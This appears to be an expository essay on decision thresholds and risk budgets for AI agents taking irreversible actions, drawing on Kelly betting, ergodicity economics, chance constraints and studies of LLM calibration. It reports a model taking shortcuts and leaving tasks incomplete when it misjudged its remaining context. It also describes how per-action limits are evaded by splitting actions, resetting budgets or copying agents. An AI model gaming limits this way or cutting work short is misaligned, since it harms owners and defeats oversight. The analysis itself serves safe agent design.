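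An agent that misjudges the length of its run starts acting at the wrong time, and it usually loses more by underestimating the length than by overestimating it. Suppose the agent in the 100-round example expects only 50 rounds. It plays safe for 44, acts in the next six, and survives them 53% of the time. Even if it then learns the true length and plays perfectly, its expected total is only about 80, which is 22 less than if it had known the length from the start. If it expects 200 rounds instead, it plays safe throughout and earns 100, a loss of 2.4. An agent that thinks at every step that it is almost finished will always act and earn about 18.

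Language models can make such mistakes about their own limits. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when its window seemed nearly full, even with plenty of room left. According to Fortune (2025), the model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. When Cognition switched on a window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, the model behaved normally again.

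These are a developer's observations of an older model, not a controlled experiment, and the shortcuts were not necessarily irreversible. Still, the observations suggest that an agent's estimate of how much room it has left can change how carefully it works. The agent's actions also usually matter to the owner after the session ends. The agent at PocketOS would have finished its task within minutes, but the company needed the database for years. A designer should therefore calculate V over the period that matters to the owner and give the agent the resulting threshold, instead of letting the agent infer one from the length of its session.

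### Gains that compound

In other tasks, a failure shrinks the payoff of every later choice instead of ending the run. For example, an agent that reinvests its trading profits has less to stake after a loss and more after a gain, so its payoffs multiply instead of adding up.

The standard example is a repeated coin toss that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, average wealth is about 131 times the starting amount because a few players have enormous fortunes. The median player has about half a percent of their starting wealth, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

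Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between taking this gamble with everything it has and holding. If it maximises expected wealth, it should act when 0.5p − 0.4(1 − p) > 0, so the threshold is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.444. If it maximises expected logarithmic growth, it should act when

p ln 1.5 + (1 − p) ln 0.6 > 0,

and the threshold becomes −ln 0.6/(ln 1.5 − ln 0.6), or about 0.557. A fair coin lies between the two thresholds, so the rules disagree about it.

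The difference depends on how much of its wealth the agent stakes. If it stakes a tenth, it gains 5% or loses 4%, and the logarithmic threshold is 0.456, close to the ordinary one. As the possible loss approaches 100%, the logarithmic threshold approaches 1, because total ruin in a compounding task is a terminal failure that no later gain can reverse.

### Kelly's result

The reason for using logarithms goes back to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before the bookmakers know them. The teams are evenly matched, and a winning one-dollar bet gains one dollar. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything each time, doubling his money with every bet.

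Now suppose the wire is right with probability p, above one half but below 1. Betting everything still maximises the gambler's expected capital, which grows by a factor of 2p per bet. At p = 0.6, ten such bets multiply his expected capital by about 6.2, but he has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. If he continues indefinitely, he goes broke with probability 1.

Kelly therefore let him bet a fixed fraction f of his current capital. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. After n bets with w wins, it has grown by a factor of

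(1 + f)^w × (1 − f)^(n−w).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the average growth rate per bet. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins w/n approaches p, so the growth rate approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. At p = 0.6, the gambler should bet a fifth of his capital each time, and his capital then grows by about 2% per bet. With base-two logarithms, the highest growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's theory, which is the result Kelly wanted.

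Kelly insisted that the logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. It appears because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. In a game that never ends, a gambler who bets this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a given number of bets, the right choice depends on how the gambler values being rich or broke. (The fraction also assumes that he knows p, so an overestimate makes him bet too much.)

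Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximise his expected gain on each bet. Kelly said his theory applies only if the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary the size of his bets.

The second condition changes the answer for the coin toss. If the agent can choose its stake, its growth rate with a fair coin is highest, at about 0.6% per round, when it stakes a quarter of its wealth. Staking some small amount raises the growth rate whenever p is above the ordinary threshold of 0.444. The higher threshold of 0.557 applies only when the agent must stake everything or nothing. So risk should mostly affect how much the agent does if it can divide the action, and whether it acts at all if it can't.

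### The dispute over growth

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Paul Samuelson said the growth argument does not show that everyone facing a long series of compounding gambles ought to maximise expected logarithmic growth. Maximising growth at every stage is the same as having a logarithmic utility function, and he denied that it comes close to maximising expected utility for people with other utility functions, however long the series. Ross (1999) summarises his point as saying that convergence in probability is too weak to support such a strong conclusion about behaviour.

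Utility functions with *constant relative risk aversion* illustrate the objection. Someone with such a function makes the same choice about a gamble over a given percentage of their wealth, however rich they are. A coefficient measures their aversion, with 0 for risk neutrality and 1 for logarithmic utility. For the all-or-nothing gamble of +50% or −40%, the threshold probability of winning is 0.444 at a coefficient of 0, 0.557 at 1, and 0.667 at 2, whether there is one round or a thousand. A longer run makes it more certain that the logarithmic player will end up ahead of the other two, but gives neither of them a reason to switch. The risk-neutral player still accepts near-certain loss for a small chance of a fortune, and the player with a coefficient of 2 still gives more weight than the logarithmic player to the bad runs that remain possible.

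Samuelson begins *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* by conceding that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him over enough plays. He still refuses to follow the rule because it does not match his own tastes for risk.

Supporters of Kelly's method accept much of this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with a simulation. A gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 simulated runs, full Kelly betting produced a median final wealth of 17,269, and 166 runs ended above 100,000. But 13% of the runs made no profit, and the worst ended at 18. Betting half the Kelly amount cut the median to 8,043 and the share of runs without a profit to under 5%. Ziemba recommends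 smaller bets like this to people who want more security. Half Kelly corresponds roughly to a relative risk aversion of 2.

The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) go further in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, arguing that the average over many parallel copies of a gamble is irrelevant to an individual, who has no access to those copies, unless people share their resources. A process is *ergodic* if that average equals the average over a long time in one copy. Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic, because the average over players rises while almost every player's wealth falls. Peters and Gell-Mann would instead evaluate a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time. This means maximizing expected value when payoffs add to wealth and expected logarithmic growth when they multiply it, without any utility function. They admit that their method offers little insight into one-off gambles,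 but think it is a mistake to treat any gamble as one-off, because it affects what a person can do afterwards.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018, revised September 2026) extends the idea to other kinds of growth. Peters and Adamou look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic. Maximising long-run growth is then the same as maximising expected utility with that function as the utility function. In some unusual processes, where fluctuations shrink as wealth rises, maximising long-run growth favours choices that an economist would call risk-seeking. Their approach, known as ergodicity economics, predicts that people's apparent risk aversion will change when the way their wealth grows changes.

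*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people's choices fitted nearly linear utility when gains and losses added up, and nearly logarithmic utility when they multiplied. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) had criticised an earlier version of the study in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. Participants made 312 choices, but the experimenters paid out on only ten of them, chosen at random, and kept final payments between 0 and about 560 dollars, so the payoffs were never fully multiplicative. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to evaluate, which could make people more cautious.

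Doctor and colleagues also reject the theoretical charge. Expected utility ranks probability distributions over final outcomes, so it doesn't need to assume that averages over copies match averages over time. In their counterexample, a player starts with 10,000 dollars and plays three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so the player is certain to end up with less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of an almost total loss. They make that loss so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate. Nearly everyone would still choose B, which leads to 10 million dollars with a probability above 99.9%.

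The example works because the run is so short. The disaster in B becomes more likely than not only after about 7,000 rounds, and in a long enough run A would come out ahead because its growth rate is higher. But AI agents also make a finite number of decisions, so they can't choose by growth rate unless that number is large enough to make the worst outcome likely.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that ergodicity economics yields few testable predictions. For a standard choice between a risky and a safe asset, it gives the same answer as expected utility with a relative risk aversion of 1. Toda sees no sign that it can handle an ordinary problem in which a person earns, spends and invests over three periods. Peters and Adamou's general mapping answers part of this complaint, since it covers more than additive and multiplicative growth. The mapping doesn't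 refute Samuelson, because a person may still care about something other than the growth of a typical run.

Baumann and colleagues report training agents to play the coin toss with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method for training agents by reward. The resulting policies lost less than staking everything each time, but they still lost money over time. A designer who wants an agent's typical run to go well therefore can't assume that training on expected reward will produce that.

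### Which rule fits which task

The simple threshold (s + L)/(G + L) fits tasks where a failure doesn't change the later options or stakes. Deleting storage volumes is usually such a task, since each deletion gains 10 whatever happened before. The agent can't reinvest its gains in larger deletions, just as Kelly's gambler, limited to one dollar a week, can't reinvest his winnings. Valuing wealth logarithmically would also barely change the threshold for a rich owner. It is still 0.990 for an owner worth a million, and rises to 0.9905 for one worth 10,000, 0.993 for one worth 2,000, and 0.998 for one worth 1,000, who would lose almost everything in one failure.

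The continuation value, V, belongs in the formula if a failure removes opportunities that the owner cannot restore. Such failures include breaking a robot that nobody can repair, losing a permission that a customer will never grant again, and bankrupting a company. Before adding V, the designer should check whether a replacement could continue the work, how long the run will last, and whether the later decisions are worth protecting.

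Expected logarithmic growth is a suitable criterion for a long run in which each result sets the size of the next stake and the owner cares about the typical outcome. Sharing wealth among copies of an agent can change which gambles are acceptable. If several agents toss independent coins and divide their combined wealth equally after every toss, the wealth of two agents still shrinks slightly over time, but the wealth of three grows by about 1.6% per round. A company with many independent accounts can therefore accept gambles that would ruin each account on its own, if it keeps redistributing the money and the accounts don't all lose at once.

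In many tasks, gains compound but a failure can end the run, as when a broker closes an account that falls below a minimum. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) study an even-money bet that succeeds 55% of the time, for which Kelly's fraction is 10%. If the player's wealth falls below 100, the run stops and the player keeps only 10. Over 50 rounds, the best fixed fraction is far below 10% for a player who starts near the minimum and approaches 10% for one who starts well above it. They prove that the best fraction is always below Kelly's when wealth moves continuously and can reach the minimum before the run is due to end. In very long runs, the size of the one-off penalty stops mattering because the growth lost by stopping outweighs it, just as V outweighs L in the formula for p*.

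With separate bets and a mild penalty, the effect can reverse. Suppose the player keeps 90 after falling below the minimum of 100. Someone who starts at 105 and stakes 22% can drop to about 82 in one bet but still receives 90. Zhang and colleagues find that the best fraction to stake near the minimum is then higher than the Kelly fraction, because someone else bears part of the loss. An agent has the same incentive if its objective counts losses only up to the point where its run ends, so its designer has to make the objective count the whole loss, including the part that falls on others.

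## Setting a limit on the total risk of a run

Every threshold so far depends on L, and designers often lack a good estimate of it. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) describes this problem for an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor for up to 20 hours without supervision. The vehicle gets better data close to the bottom, but a current may push it into the ground. Ono and Williams found it hard to compare the value of a scientific discovery with the cost of losing the vehicle, so any value they assigned to a crash would have been arbitrary. An operator can more easily require that the chance of a crash stay below 0.1% per mission and let the planner find the best route within that limit.

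Control engineers call such a limit a *chance constraint*. For an AI agent, it is a *risk budget*, a limit on the probability of at least one irreversible failure over the whole run. A risk budget makes most sense when the first failure does most of the damage, as a terminal failure does. It fits less well when losses add up, because a run with one wrong deletion counts the same as a run with ten.

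### Dividing the budget equally

Suppose the owner of the storage volumes accepts a 5% chance of any wrong deletion in a run of 1,000 decisions. The simplest way to stay within this budget uses *Boole's inequality*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. If qᵢ is the failure probability of deletion i, then

P(at least one failure) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ.

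This holds whether or not the failures are independent, so the agent only has to keep the sum below 0.05. Splitting this limit equally allows each decision a risk of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, so the agent may delete a volume only if p is at least 0.99995, compared with 0.99 under the one-decision rule.

If the failures are independent, the exact limit comes from (1 − q)^1,000 = 0.95, which gives q = 0.0000513, so Boole's inequality is only about 2.5% too strict. The gap is wider for large budgets (with a budget of 50%, Boole's inequality gives 0.0005 and the exact limit is 0.00069) and when failures tend to happen together. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on running power grids, points out that the excess caution from failures happening together remains however the budget is divided, because adding the probabilities ignores the overlap between failures.

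Equal splitting wastes far more than Boole's inequality does. Suppose the thousand volumes fall into three groups.

| Group | Volumes | Failure probability q of each | Expected gain per deletion | Expected gain per 0.001 of risk | Total risk of deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 400 | 0.00001 | 9.99 | 999 | 0.004 |
| Old test data | 400 | 0.0001 | 9.90 | 99 | 0.04 |
| Unlabelled volumes | 200 | 0.002 | 8.00 | 4 | 0.4 |

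With an equal split, the agent deletes only the temporary files and uses less than a tenth of its budget. The shares for the 600 volumes it archives go unused. It would do better to start with the deletions that gain the most per unit of risk and continue until the budget runs out. It could then delete all the temporary files and test data, for a total risk of 0.044, and use the remaining 0.006 on three unlabelled volumes.

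| Policy | Deletions | Expected total payoff | Chance of at least one wrong deletion, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-decision threshold of 0.99 | 1,000 | 9,556 | 36% |
| Equal split of a 5% budget | 400 | 3,996 | 0.4% |
| Highest gain per unit of risk first | 803 | 7,980 | 4.9% |

The safest deletions come first here only because they all gain the same 10. A large volume with G = 500 and q = 0.004 would gain about 124 per 0.001 of risk, so the agent should delete it before any of the test data, although it is forty times as likely to be a mistake. (A single action that would take up much of the budget can upset this ranking, because it may not fit into what is left.)

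Ono and Williams call the division of a risk budget among decisions *risk allocation*, and explain it with a racing car. A driver who must keep the chance of a crash below 0.1% should leave a wide margin to the wall on the straights and a narrow one at the corner, where driving close to the wall saves time. Their algorithm starts from an equal split and plans the best route under it. It then moves some of the unused risk to the steps where the safety margin holds the vehicle back, and plans again. It repeats this until the route stops improving. The route never gets worse from one round to the next, though the final one may not be the best possible.

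They tested the algorithm in a simulation of the underwater vehicle, with a 5% limit on the chance of a crash over 20 steps. An older method that spreads risk evenly kept that chance below 1 in 100,000, but the vehicle's average height above the seafloor was 99.3. Their algorithm lowered the height to 55.2 with a 3.7% chance of a crash. Part of this improvement came from avoiding the older method's very cautious approximation, rather than from allocating risk differently. A third method, based on random samples, reached 51.1 but exceeded the limit with an 8.5% chance of a crash.

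### The shadow price

The best allocation turns out to be the expected-value rule with a larger loss. Deleting a volume instead of archiving it gains pG − qL − s on average and uses q of the budget. Let λ be the gain per unit of risk at which the budget runs out. The agent should delete a volume if

(pG − qL − s)/q > λ,

which is the same as pG − q(L + λ) > s. The action threshold is therefore

p* = (s + L + λ) / (G + L + λ).

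Economists call λ a *shadow price*. It measures how much more the agent could earn with a slightly larger risk budget. λ replaces the continuation value V in the formula, but it measures what the agent could earn by taking the same risk elsewhere rather than what the agent would forfeit by failing.

In the example, the budget runs out partway through the unlabelled volumes. Deleting one of these gains 8 for a risk of 0.002, so λ = 8/0.002 = 4,000. The threshold is 4,990/5,000 = 0.998, and each extra percentage point of budget is worth 40. The equal split's threshold of 0.99995 would make sense only if the loss from a wrong deletion were 199,990, about 200 times the loss the owner named.

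A limit on total risk implies a value for the loss from a failure, even if the designer set the limit to avoid choosing one. The 5% limit lowers the owner's expected payoff by 1,576 compared with the one-decision rule, and treats each wrong deletion as if it caused a loss of 4,990. The designer can calculate this implied loss and ask the owner whether it seems reasonable. The limit is too strict if the owner is sure that L is 990, but the extra caution may be justified if the true loss could easily be several times higher, as at PocketOS.

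λ also depends on the other volumes in the run. With a thousand volumes of test data instead of 400, the risk budget would run out before the agent had deleted all the test data, so λ would rise to 99,000 and the threshold to 0.9999. The agent would then archive an unlabelled volume that it might have deleted in the smaller run, even though the volume itself was unchanged. If the whole run carried less than 5% risk, λ would be zero and the threshold would return to 0.99.

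Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, use such a penalty when each decision affects later ones. Their method records in the system's state whether it has already failed, and applies the penalty λ if the run ends in failure. They prove that this finds the exact optimum when there are finitely many states and actions. In harder problems, engineers may have to find the penalty by trial and error. *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (2022), for example, tunes the penalty until the system is safe enough and leaves its exact relation to the risk limit for future work.

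The exact solution can look strange for a storage agent, because the agent's threshold would drop from 0.998 back to 0.99 just after it had destroyed a needed volume. After the first failure, λ applies whatever the agent does next, so it no longer affects the best policy for the rest of the run.

Schmid and colleagues also show that the optimum may require choosing at random between two policies before the run starts. The storage agent could delete only the temporary files and test data in about 98% of runs, and every volume in the other 2%. The chance of a failure would be exactly 5% before the draw, and the average payoff would be slightly higher than if the agent deleted three unlabelled volumes in every run. But in the 2% of runs where it deletes every volume, the chance of losing data would be 36%. An owner who wants every run to stay below 5% has to rule out such draws explicitly.

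### When decisions arrive one at a time

The allocation above assumes that the agent can see all thousand volumes before it starts. Agents more often face choices one at a time, and the obvious method is to keep a running total of the risk and stop acting when the budget is used up. Suppose the unlabelled volumes come first. All of them pass the one-decision threshold, so the agent deletes 25 before the budget runs out, earns 200 on average, and has to archive the other 975.

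Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, found a similar problem in a simulation. Their system decides whether an agent may carry out each proposed action directly or must first verify it, try it in a sandbox or get human approval. It weighs the action's expected harm against the resources each check requires, using the same weights throughout a run of 20 actions. A second version also kept a running total of the expected harm from directly executed actions, and sent further actions to be checked once the total reached a set limit. With the limit, the share of runs with at least one serious failure rose from 7.02% to 11.82%, although both versions used the same amount of computing.

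Zhang, Shen and colleagues explain that once the risk budget was used up, the agent had to check low-risk actions late in the run, which prevented little harm. The version with a budget also sent fewer actions for human approval (4.3% instead of 8.7%), and when both versions sent the same share, they did about equally well. The researchers assumed how well each check works, so the result is evidence only about how to allocate checks. It still supports using a single λ from the start of a run. The storage agent could estimate λ from earlier runs, apply the threshold of 0.998 to every volume, and keep the running total as a last safeguard.

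The total is also only as accurate as the estimates that go into it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that a budget limits expected harm if the estimate entered for each action is at least as large as the action's true expected harm. In their simulation, the estimate was too low for 54% of the directly executed actions, because estimates that are right on average are often too low in particular cases. The harm from those actions exceeded a budget of 0.08 by 2% and a budget of 0.04 by 10%.

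### Splitting, resetting and copying

An agent can evade a limit on each action by *splitting* a risky action into many smaller ones. Suppose an agent may take any action with a failure probability of up to 0.005%, and deleting an archive has a failure probability of 5%. If the agent deletes the archive as a thousand separate files, each with a thousandth of the risk, every deletion is within the limit. A budget that adds up the risks prevents this, because the total stays the same however finely the agent divides the action.

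The sum is right only if the agent assesses each step in light of the earlier ones. Deleting either a volume or its backup is almost harmless while the other exists, so an agent that judges both deletions from the starting position adds almost nothing to its total and still loses the data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) makes a similar argument about sequences of actions, though it is concerned with far larger harms, including human extinction. Osogami argues that developers can find and exclude harmful single actions, and that short combinations of the remaining actions may still carry little risk, but that nobody can be certain the risk stays low over thousands or millions of optimised actions. He therefore proposes that regulators limit how long an agent may act autonomously.

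A budget also fails to limit total risk if it resets every session. An agent that gets a new 5% budget each day and uses all of it has a 64% chance of at least one failure after 20 working days, if the days are independent. The same problem arises when many copies of an agent each receive a full budget. If 100 independent copies each use a full 5% budget, the chance that at least one fails is 99.4%.

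Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with purchasing agents. Their budget is an amount of money instead of a probability, but the accounting is the same. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. A price alert then made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time. Every order was within the individual limits, yet the company's exposure exceeded its tolerance in all 300 simulated runs. The exposure averaged 2.4 times the permitted amount with fifty agents and 48 times with a thousand.

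Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then gave all the agents one shared account. Before an order goes out, a program outside the agents' control reserves a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery, and refuses the order if the total would exceed the budget. This kept average exposure at about half the tolerance, however many agents there were. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the individual limits let all of it through, but the shared account let through only $459,000, regardless of how small the orders were.

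Stopping all agents once the observed losses reached the limit worked less well. When the system learned of losses late, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the agents had already committed the company to orders it couldn't undo. If the limit is on having *any* irreversible failure, this method always stops the agents too late, because it acts only after a failure has happened.

Shared budgets have their own drawbacks. After a burst of buying, ordinary orders had to wait until the budget was renewed. A single faulty workflow could use up the whole shared budget, which cut a neighbouring workflow's output to 48% of normal. Giving each workflow its own smaller budget within the company's total raised this to 89%. Spreading purchases over time still got around the limit. When budgets were renewed in each of three periods, 72% of a campaign spaced out in this way got through. A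 single budget covering all three periods either blocked ordinary work or had no effect.

The designer must therefore decide what counts as one run. In a discussion of how to measure computing, Osogami points out that this is often unclear because one agent may store results that another uses later. Assigning the risk budget to the owner who bears the loss avoids some of this difficulty, since the owner stays the same when a session ends or more copies of the agent are made.

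The number of decisions, n, may also be unknown. If an agent uses the limit of 0.00005 because it expects 1,000 decisions and then makes 10,000, the chance of a failure can reach 39% instead of 5%. One remedy is to give decision number i a share of 0.05/[i(i + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than 0.05, even in an endless run. But the first decision gets half of the total and the thousandth gets only 0.00000005, so the agent soon stops deleting anything. The shares have to shrink toward zero in an endless run, because any constant risk per decision, however small, eventually leads to a failure if the failures are independent. A fixed penalty per failure doesn't require the agent to know n, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

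### Treating very small probabilities as zero

An agent could also do the opposite and ignore any risk below some cutoff. *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes such a cutoff for AI agents, to stop people from exploiting them with improbable promises of enormous payoffs. The standard example is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to pay back a billion dollars tomorrow. If the chance of repayment is even slightly above one in a billion, handing over the dollar has positive expected value.

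The cutoff is dangerous when applied to each decision separately. If an agent ignores independent risks of 1 in 10,000 and takes one in each of 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Ignoring these risks does no harm when L = 990, since the one-decision rule accepts a risk of up to 1 in 100 anyway. But if each volume holds irreplaceable records and a wrong deletion loses 10 million, each deletion gains 10 and has an expected loss of 1,000. Over the whole run, the agent gains about 100,000 and has an expected loss of 10 million.

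Small chances of success add up in the same way, so ignoring each one can be a mistake. Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from Rethink Priorities, discusses an example in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth and people could build a billion missiles, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires, although a billion missiles would have a 63% chance of success.

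Clatterbuck defends rounding down because evidence often can't distinguish between very small probabilities. Someone whose ruler shows only centimetres can't tell a board of 10.4 cm from one of 10.6 cm. Likewise, the evidence may fit any probability between zero and 1 in 900 million, so a calculation that depends on the exact value rests on guesswork. Including every such possibility could also make the decision depend on several tiny probabilities, each attached to an enormous payoff and none supported by much evidence. Clatterbuck leaves open whether anyone should ignore small chances that they know precisely, such as those of a fair roulette wheel.

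This defence is stronger for the mugger's promise than for storage. Clatterbuck accepts that people have good reason to act on the more cautious end of a range of probabilities when the evidence allows that range and one kind of error is much worse than the other. Archiving costs almost nothing and a wrong deletion may cost millions, so the storage agent should use the higher estimate of q. Repetition also provides more evidence. Nobody can tell from one volume whether its risk is zero or 1 in 10,000, but if the higher figure were right, records of 100,000 similar deletions would probably contain about ten failures.

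Whether a risk is rounded down to zero also depends on how finely someone divides it. Clatterbuck gives the example of a driver with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on the way to the shop. The chance of an accident in any one inch of the journey is far smaller, so a driver who considers each inch separately could ignore them all and leave the seatbelt off. Splitting an action into small enough parts puts the risk of each part below the cutoff, just as it would put it below a limit on the risk of each action.

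In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) discusses a way to keep the cutoff without this result. Under this approach, people facing the same kind of choice should consider their choices together, and none of them should ignore the risk if the total probability is above the cutoff. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the same idea to one person making a series of trades, who should look at the total change in probability. For an agent, the cutoff would then apply to the whole run. If its owner is willing to ignore a total risk of 1 in 10,000, and the run has 10,000 decisions with separate risks, the agent may ignore the risk in each decision only if it is below 1 in 100 million.

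The total also depends on whether the risks are independent. As Kosonen notes, any number of people could pay the mugger without making a payout likely, because either he has the power to pay or he doesn't. Similarly, if all copies of the storage agent share a belief, the chance that the belief is wrong doesn't grow with the number of deletions.

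## How well language models estimate probabilities and apply thresholds

Every rule so far compares a success probability p with a threshold, but an AI agent never sees p itself. It has only a *stated probability*, the number that its language model reports or implies for p. Even a storage agent that knows its threshold is 0.99 can delete volumes it should archive, for any of three reasons:

- Its stated probability is wrong. It gives 0.995 to a group of volumes of which only 97% are unused.
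- Its stated probability shifts when somebody mentions the stakes. It gives 0.97 if the prompt describes only the volume and 0.995 if the prompt also lists the payoffs, although the payoffs are no evidence about who uses the volume.
- Its action doesn't follow from its stated probability. It gives 0.97 and deletes the volume anyway.

An owner who sees only the missing volume can't tell which of these happened, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, better estimates don't help an agent that ignores them.

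### Getting a probability out of a language model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it for a number, which researchers call a verbal report. The model also computes a probability for every possible next token, so a developer with access to its internals can instead ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. Another method is to ask the same question several times and average the numbers, or count how often the answer is yes. Some recent models return probabilities directly. For example, TypeSafe's Jev takes a description of a situation and a question about it, and returns probabilities instead of text.

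These methods can give very different numbers for the same question. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared them on 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. They asked whether a given label was right and, separately, whether it was wrong. The probabilities of "yes" to these two questions should add up to 1.

| Model and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
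|---|---|---|
| Jev, direct probability | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbal report | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 41.7% |

Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. If the storage agent worked this way, it might answer "no" to both "is this volume in use?" and "is this volume not in use?", and its decision would depend on which question the developer wrote.

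These gaps are large for the storage agent, because deletion is worthwhile only at probabilities between 0.99 and 1. The gap may be smaller in that range for Jev, which was inconsistent mainly where it was uncertain. Qwen's token probabilities were no more consistent where the model was confident. A model can also pass the test perfectly with incorrect probabilities, for example by giving every statement 0.7 and every negation 0.3.

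Precision is another problem near 0.99. Jev returns two decimals, so the only values it can give at or above the storage threshold are 0.99 and 1.00. It can't express the thresholds of 0.998 and 0.99995 from the risk budget. Verbal reports also tend to cluster on round numbers. Counting "yes" answers is no better, because it would take around a thousand samples per volume to tell 0.99 from 0.995. Even then, the count would measure how much the model's answers vary, which need not match how often such volumes are in use.

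Repeated sampling also has to include the reasoning, because a developer who repeats only the final question misses much of the uncertainty. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each. Typically about half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Two copies of the storage agent with the same evidence could end up on opposite sides of the 0.99 threshold because they reasoned differently.

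The answer format can also affect how accurate a model's probabilities are. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev 365 problems whose true probabilities followed from the information in the question. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.08 on average when it answered yes-or-no questions. They were off by 0.24 when it had to choose between the options "True" and "False", mostly because it gave "True" too much probability. Porcedda works through a case in which a wrong decision has a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person has a loss of 45. At Jev's stated probability of 0.632, treating the proposition as true minimizes the expected loss, but a statistical correction lowers the probability to 0.400, which changes the best decision to treating it as false.

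### Overconfidence on agent tasks

An agent often has to predict whether it will succeed at something before trying it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for such predictions on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker to the stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

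Barkan and colleagues then gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. After each use of a tool, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but they also gained it, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

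A fixed threshold is dangerous for an agent whose confidence rises with every step regardless of how the work is going, because its estimate will cross the threshold if the task is long enough.

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, and later models may be better or worse calibrated. The benchmarks' tests can also distort the figures, because a model that rightly expects to succeed counts as overconfident if a test rejects its correct solution. Predicting one's own success at programming is also a different task from judging whether anybody uses a storage volume.

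Averages over a whole benchmark also reveal little about calibration near 0.99, where an irreversible action becomes worthwhile. Suppose the owner checks volumes that the agent gave at least a 0.99 probability of being unused, and finds none in use. She needs to check 299 of them to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For a failure rate of 0.2%, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.998, she needs about 1,500. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and a model gives very high probabilities to only some of them. A benchmark of this size can expose gross overconfidence, but it can hardly establish whether a model that states 0.99 is right 99% or 98% of the time.

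### How training on comparisons can distort a probability

Part of the problem may come from training. Developers often train models on comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade each one. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a positive score and assumes that option i beats option j with probability

score(i) / [score(i) + score(j)].

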